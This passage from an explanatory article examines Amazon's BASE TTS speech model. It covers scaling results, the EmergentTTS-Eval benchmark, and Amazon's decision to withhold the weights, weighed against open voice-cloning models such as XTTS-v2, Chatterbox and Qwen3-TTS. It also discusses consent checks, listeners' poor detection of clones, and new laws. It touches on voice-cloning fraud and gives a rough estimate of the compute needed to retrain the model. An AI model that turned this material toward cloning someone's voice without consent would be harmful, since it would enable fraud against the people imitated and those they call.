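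However, the smallest of these models is about the size of BASE-large and was trained on nearly as much data, so the experiment begins above the range where Amazon reported its jump. Ye and colleagues also started from Llama, Meta's family of text models, so their models, unlike SpeechGPT, had learned a great deal about English before they processed any speech. The results therefore cannot show how well a model can learn to understand text from recordings alone.

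The *Llasa* demonstration page offers three random readings of each test sentence from every model. Two of the sentences are Amazon's. Having several readings is useful because a model that samples its tokens can read the same line well once and badly the next time. Ye and colleagues generated many readings, used another program to choose among them, and got more expressive speech without retraining. Some abilities that seem to be missing may therefore be ones that a model shows only occasionally.

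The choice of tokens may matter as much as scale. *ProsodyLM* (2025) reported that language models trained on conventional speech tokens showed no obvious emergent ability to process prosody, but that such abilities appeared when each word had its own prosody tokens. Amazon's results are compatible with this, since it designed its speechcodes to preserve prosody. Together, the findings suggest that a larger model does not necessarily make up for poor tokens.

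Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, an Apple paper, covered a far wider range of scales. Their models are not text-to-speech systems. They take a recording and continue it, with no text at all, and use diffusion instead of predicting tokens in sequence. The team trained models of about 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters, with ten computing budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations. A single formula predicted their error on unseen speech, $L$, from the number of parameters, $N$, and the amount of data, $D$:

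$$L = E + \left(a N^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula is smooth, and its predictions were off by less than 5% on average.

The Apple team then related this error to measures closer to what a listener would notice, such as how closely the sequences of speech sounds matched those of real speech. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted:

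$$M = \ell + \frac{h - \ell}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

The measure $M$ stays near one limit ($\ell$ or $h$) while a model is poor, changes quickly around the midpoint $L_0$, and flattens near the other limit. The constant $k$ sets how steep the middle is. If the linguist's scores for BASE TTS followed a similar curve, BASE-small could be on the low flat part, BASE-medium past the steep part and BASE-large near the top, even though the underlying error fell smoothly. This is an analogy from a different kind of model, but it accounts for Amazon's results without any sudden change in what the network learned.

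Ramapuram and colleagues also trained a 16-billion-parameter model on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It is not part of that series because it has a different design and takes extra input from a speech recogniser. It produced emotional speech in several voices and languages but could not stay coherent for long. A model can evidently learn expressive delivery well before it can stay coherent for long, so lively prosody alone is weak evidence that a speech model understands its text.

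### What became of the test set

Amazon published its 140 test sentences, though not the model. In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) expanded them into a benchmark of 1,645. They dropped compound nouns, partly because current systems already handled them well, and merged punctuation into other categories. For each of the five remaining categories, a language model added 50 sentences to Amazon's 20, then wrote harder versions of all 70 in three rounds, for a total of 280. They also added a category for web addresses, formulas and tongue twisters.

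Having people score that much speech would be slow, so Manku and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge pairs of audio clips, one from the system under test and one from gpt-4o-mini-tts, an OpenAI speech model. A system's win rate is the share of pairs it wins, with ties counting as half a win, so 50% means parity with the OpenAI model.

To check Gemini's reliability as a judge, eight people compared 512 pairs from eight systems. Their ranking of the systems had a 90.5% correlation with Gemini's. That is high, but with only eight systems, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on would give the same figure. Gemini's judgments can separate strong systems from weak ones but are less dependable for systems of similar quality.

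The systems tested did not include BASE TTS. Tortoise, its closest rival in Amazon's comparison, won 17.67% of its pairs, and Bark won 8.90%. The best result was 65.17%, for OpenAI's gpt-4o-audio-preview with a voice called Ballad and instructions suited to each category. Switching the voice to Alloy, with the same instructions, lowered the model's win rate on emotions from 88.84% to 61.64%. Since the choice of voice can affect results this much, Amazon's reliance on two voices is a weakness.

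Fish Audio (2026) reported a win rate of 81.88% for its S2 model over five of the six categories, the highest in its comparison. Fish Audio had first used Gemini 3 Pro to rewrite every test sentence. S2 accepts instructions such as "whisper" within the text, so for a sentence like the one about Lucy, Gemini could infer that Tom is whispering, and S2 would only have to produce the whisper. In Amazon's test, the speech model had to do both. The 81.88% therefore measures how well S2 follows instructions more than how well it understands a text.

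In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash speech model scored 78.00% without added instructions, though the judge was also a Gemini model. Kokoro-82M is much smaller, with 82 million parameters, about half as many as BASE-small. It scored 46.78% on complex syntax and 43.39% on questions, close to parity with OpenAI's model. The judge may have declared many ties in these categories, where differences are subtle, but the result makes it hard to argue that such sentences require 400 million parameters. Kokoro-82M scored only 18.03% on emotions and 5.89% on paralinguistics, the two categories where BASE-large had also done worst.

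## The decision not to release the model, and voice cloning since

Łajszczak and colleagues explained why they withheld BASE TTS in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They wrote that the model's ability to copy voices could provide synthetic voices for people who had lost their own through accident or illness, subject to informed consent and privacy reviews. Because people could also misuse this ability, they decided not to open-source the model "as a precautionary measure".

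Amazon's researchers did not discuss who might misuse the model or how, compare the risk with that of models already available, or give conditions for a later release. They ruled out only open-sourcing the model, so Amazon remained free to sell speech made with the same technology.

The team withheld the weights and the recordings but published much of the recipe, including the network's dimensions, the learning rate and the steps for cleaning the transcripts. The computing required would not have stopped another company from following it. One pass through 100,000 hours of speech, or about 11 billion tokens, takes SpeechGPT roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could do in about six hours. Training takes more than one pass, and the tokenizer and decoder require further computing, but collecting and transcribing the speech was probably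 harder. The decision therefore mattered most to people who could not train such a model themselves, including most fraudsters and many academic researchers.

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 362*, Clark (2024) presented BASE TTS as another success for scaling ("No surprises here") and did not mention that Amazon was withholding the model.

### From research model to commercial service

On 8 May 2024, about three months after the paper, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a "generative engine" for its speech service, Polly (AWS, 2024). The launch post, *A new generative engine and three voices are now generally available*, named BASE as the technology behind the new voices. AWS's *Document History for Amazon Polly* dates the engine's addition to the user guide to 28 March, so Amazon was probably preparing the product within weeks of publishing the research.

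The user guide describes the engine almost in the words of the paper's abstract, listing a billion-parameter transformer, speech codes, a convolution-based decoder and emergent abilities. However, AWS trained it on both proprietary and publicly available data, and Łajszczak and colleagues reported using only public-domain speech. Polly therefore probably runs a descendant of the paper's model, not the same weights.

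The engine started with three English voices. It had 27 by August 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Polly launches more synthetic generative voices* (2025), and 43 in nine languages by mid-2026. AWS's *Amazon Polly expands Generative TTS engine with 10 new voices* (2026) also announced that customers could send text and receive audio at the same time. This lets an application start speaking a chatbot's answer before the chatbot has finished writing it, a use the BASE TTS team had in mind.

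Polly's customers choose a voice by name, and the guide to the generative engine describes no way to supply a reference clip. Amazon could therefore sell natural-sounding speech without letting customers copy a stranger's voice.

Amazon hosts the model and can change it at any time, which is a drawback for customers. AWS warns that an update may slightly alter how a voice sounds, which could be noticeable across a season of podcasts. Someone with the weights could keep using the old version. Polly's emergency stop halts the engine when invented speech seems likely, usually at the end of a sentence, but it sometimes cuts off a real word halfway through.

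### Amazon's speech research in 2026

Amazon continued to work on voice cloning. In spring 2026, Amazon Science's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* described how to make a voice recorded in English speak Spanish or German without an English accent. The researchers trained on data mostly from the target region, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. They also generated more expressive reference clips with classifier-free guidance, a method that strengthens the influence of a chosen input on the model's output.

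In MUSHRA tests, scores rose by between 5.5% for Australian English and 20.05% for Southern US English, compared with Amazon's previous models. The article reports only these percentage gains, so it is unclear how close the voices come to human speech. The techniques let Amazon extend a small number of recorded voices to many languages and regions. A company can therefore use cloning heavily internally even if it offers customers only preset voices. Amazon Science did not discuss consent or misuse.

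The same research addressed the invented and missing words in BASE TTS's speech. Unlike SpeechGPT, the newer system predicts phonemes and their durations before generating speech. This restores part of the older pipeline that BASE TTS had dropped and helps with words such as "lead" that have two pronunciations.

Software then compares the length of the finished audio with the prediction. If they differ greatly, the system can generate the passage again with different settings. These measures and better filtering of the training data reduced critical errors to less than one second per hour of long-form speech. Amazon counts hallucinations, cutoffs of more than one word and mismatches with the text as critical errors, so a badly stressed sentence would not affect the figure.

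*Better speech synthesis for audiobooks* (van Korlaar, 23 October 2026) presented "controllable text to speech", which makes narration more expressive and characters' voices more distinct and consistent. Van Korlaar had been one of the five main contributors to BASE TTS, whose largest version still struggled with emotional dialogue and whispering.

### The case for withholding and the case against

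The main argument for Amazon's decision is that a developer cannot take weights back after releasing them. Microsoft, for example, openly released a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025. In September it removed the text-to-speech code from its public repository, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent, but others had already made copies, and these stayed online. Microsoft was more cautious with another cloning model, which can make any speaker appear to laugh or cry. *EmoCtrl-TTS*, the company's paper on that model, describes it as purely a research project and says Microsoft has no plans for a product or wider public access.

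A company that hosts a model can also decide who uses it and for what. OpenAI took this approach with Voice Engine, announced in March 2024, which could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. OpenAI already used the model for the preset voices in its products, much as Amazon would do with Polly, but gave only a small group of partners access to cloning. The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. One partner, a hospital group in Rhode Island, recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Łajszczak and colleagues had hoped for this kind of use, and OpenAI did not have to publish the weights to allow it.

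Critics of withholding the model can point out that voice-cloning models were already freely available. One of them, Bark, nearly matched BASE TTS on speaker similarity in Amazon's tests, though its speech was far less accurate and natural. Tortoise, the closest rival overall, may have been good enough for a recorded message over a poor phone line.

BASE TTS had a clearer advantage over Tortoise in speed, because it could respond fast enough for a live conversation in a stolen voice. But XTTS-v2, which the company Coqui had released in late 2023, could also begin playing speech in under 200 milliseconds, and it cloned a voice from a six-second clip. Coqui shut down soon afterwards, but its model remained available. Amazon did not include XTTS-v2 in its comparison, so it is uncertain how much releasing BASE TTS would have added.

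Withholding the model also made it harder to study. Łajszczak and colleagues acknowledged that the make-up of their training data could affect how well the model performed for linguistic, ethnic, dialectal and gender minorities, and called for research to measure this. Outsiders can test Polly's preset voices, but they cannot give BASE TTS clips of speakers with different accents and compare the cloned voices. They also cannot use its output to train and test detectors before criminals have access to something similar. Amazon could have allowed such work by giving vetted researchers supervised access without publishing the weights.

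Other developers soon made comparable systems public. Resemble AI released Chatterbox in 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial. The software adds an inaudible watermark to its output, but users can delete that step from the code. In 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen3-TTS under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It needs only three seconds of reference audio to clone a voice, and its fastest version produces its first sound after 97 milliseconds, about the same as BASE TTS. Fish Audio also published the weights of S2 but requires a separate licence for commercial use, a condition that is unlikely to deter fraudsters.

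By 2026, withholding BASE TTS could no longer keep fast, convincing voice cloning from the public. Amazon's decision may have delayed some misuse in 2024, when there were fewer good alternatives, but nobody has measured such an effect.

### Consent checks, detection and fraud

Hosting a model prevents misuse only if the company checks what its users do. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, published a test of six companies that sold voice cloning. At four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio because the services had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent and typically only required the user to tick a box. Descript and Resemble AI took more steps to verify consent. These results weaken the argument that a hosted service is safer than an open model. They do not apply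 to Polly's generative voices, because users do not submit a clip.

Listeners offer little protection against voice cloning because they often mistake clones for real voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people pairs of clips and asked whether the speaker was the same. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, participants said the speaker was the same about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or generated, they correctly identified the generated ones only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues found that people judged 58% of clones to be human, compared with 62% of genuine recordings.

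Participants in both studies knew that some of the voices might be artificial. A parent who answers a call from what sounds like their crying child has no such warning and has to decide quickly, so the results may overstate how well people would detect a fake voice in a real fraud. But a parent knows the child's voice and can ask a question only the child could answer.

Fraud statistics are less informative. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that they had lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024. That total includes scams such as fake text messages and calls from people posing as officials, and does not separate out those that used cloned voices. Many victims never report a fraud, and some who do may not know that the voice was synthetic. The total therefore cannot show how much harm voice cloning causes, let alone how much Amazon prevented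 by withholding BASE TTS.

### New legal rules

In March 2024 Tennessee went further than the FCC's robocall ruling by passing the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against unauthorised use. It also allows legal action against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A general text-to-speech model has many other uses, so the law would probably not have stopped Amazon from releasing BASE TTS. In April 2025 members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a nationwide right over digital copies of one's voice and likeness and impose similar liability for products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies.

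The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Those who use such systems to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. A company like Amazon can mark every clip that leaves its servers, but a developer that builds a watermark into an open model, as Resemble AI did, cannot stop users from removing it.
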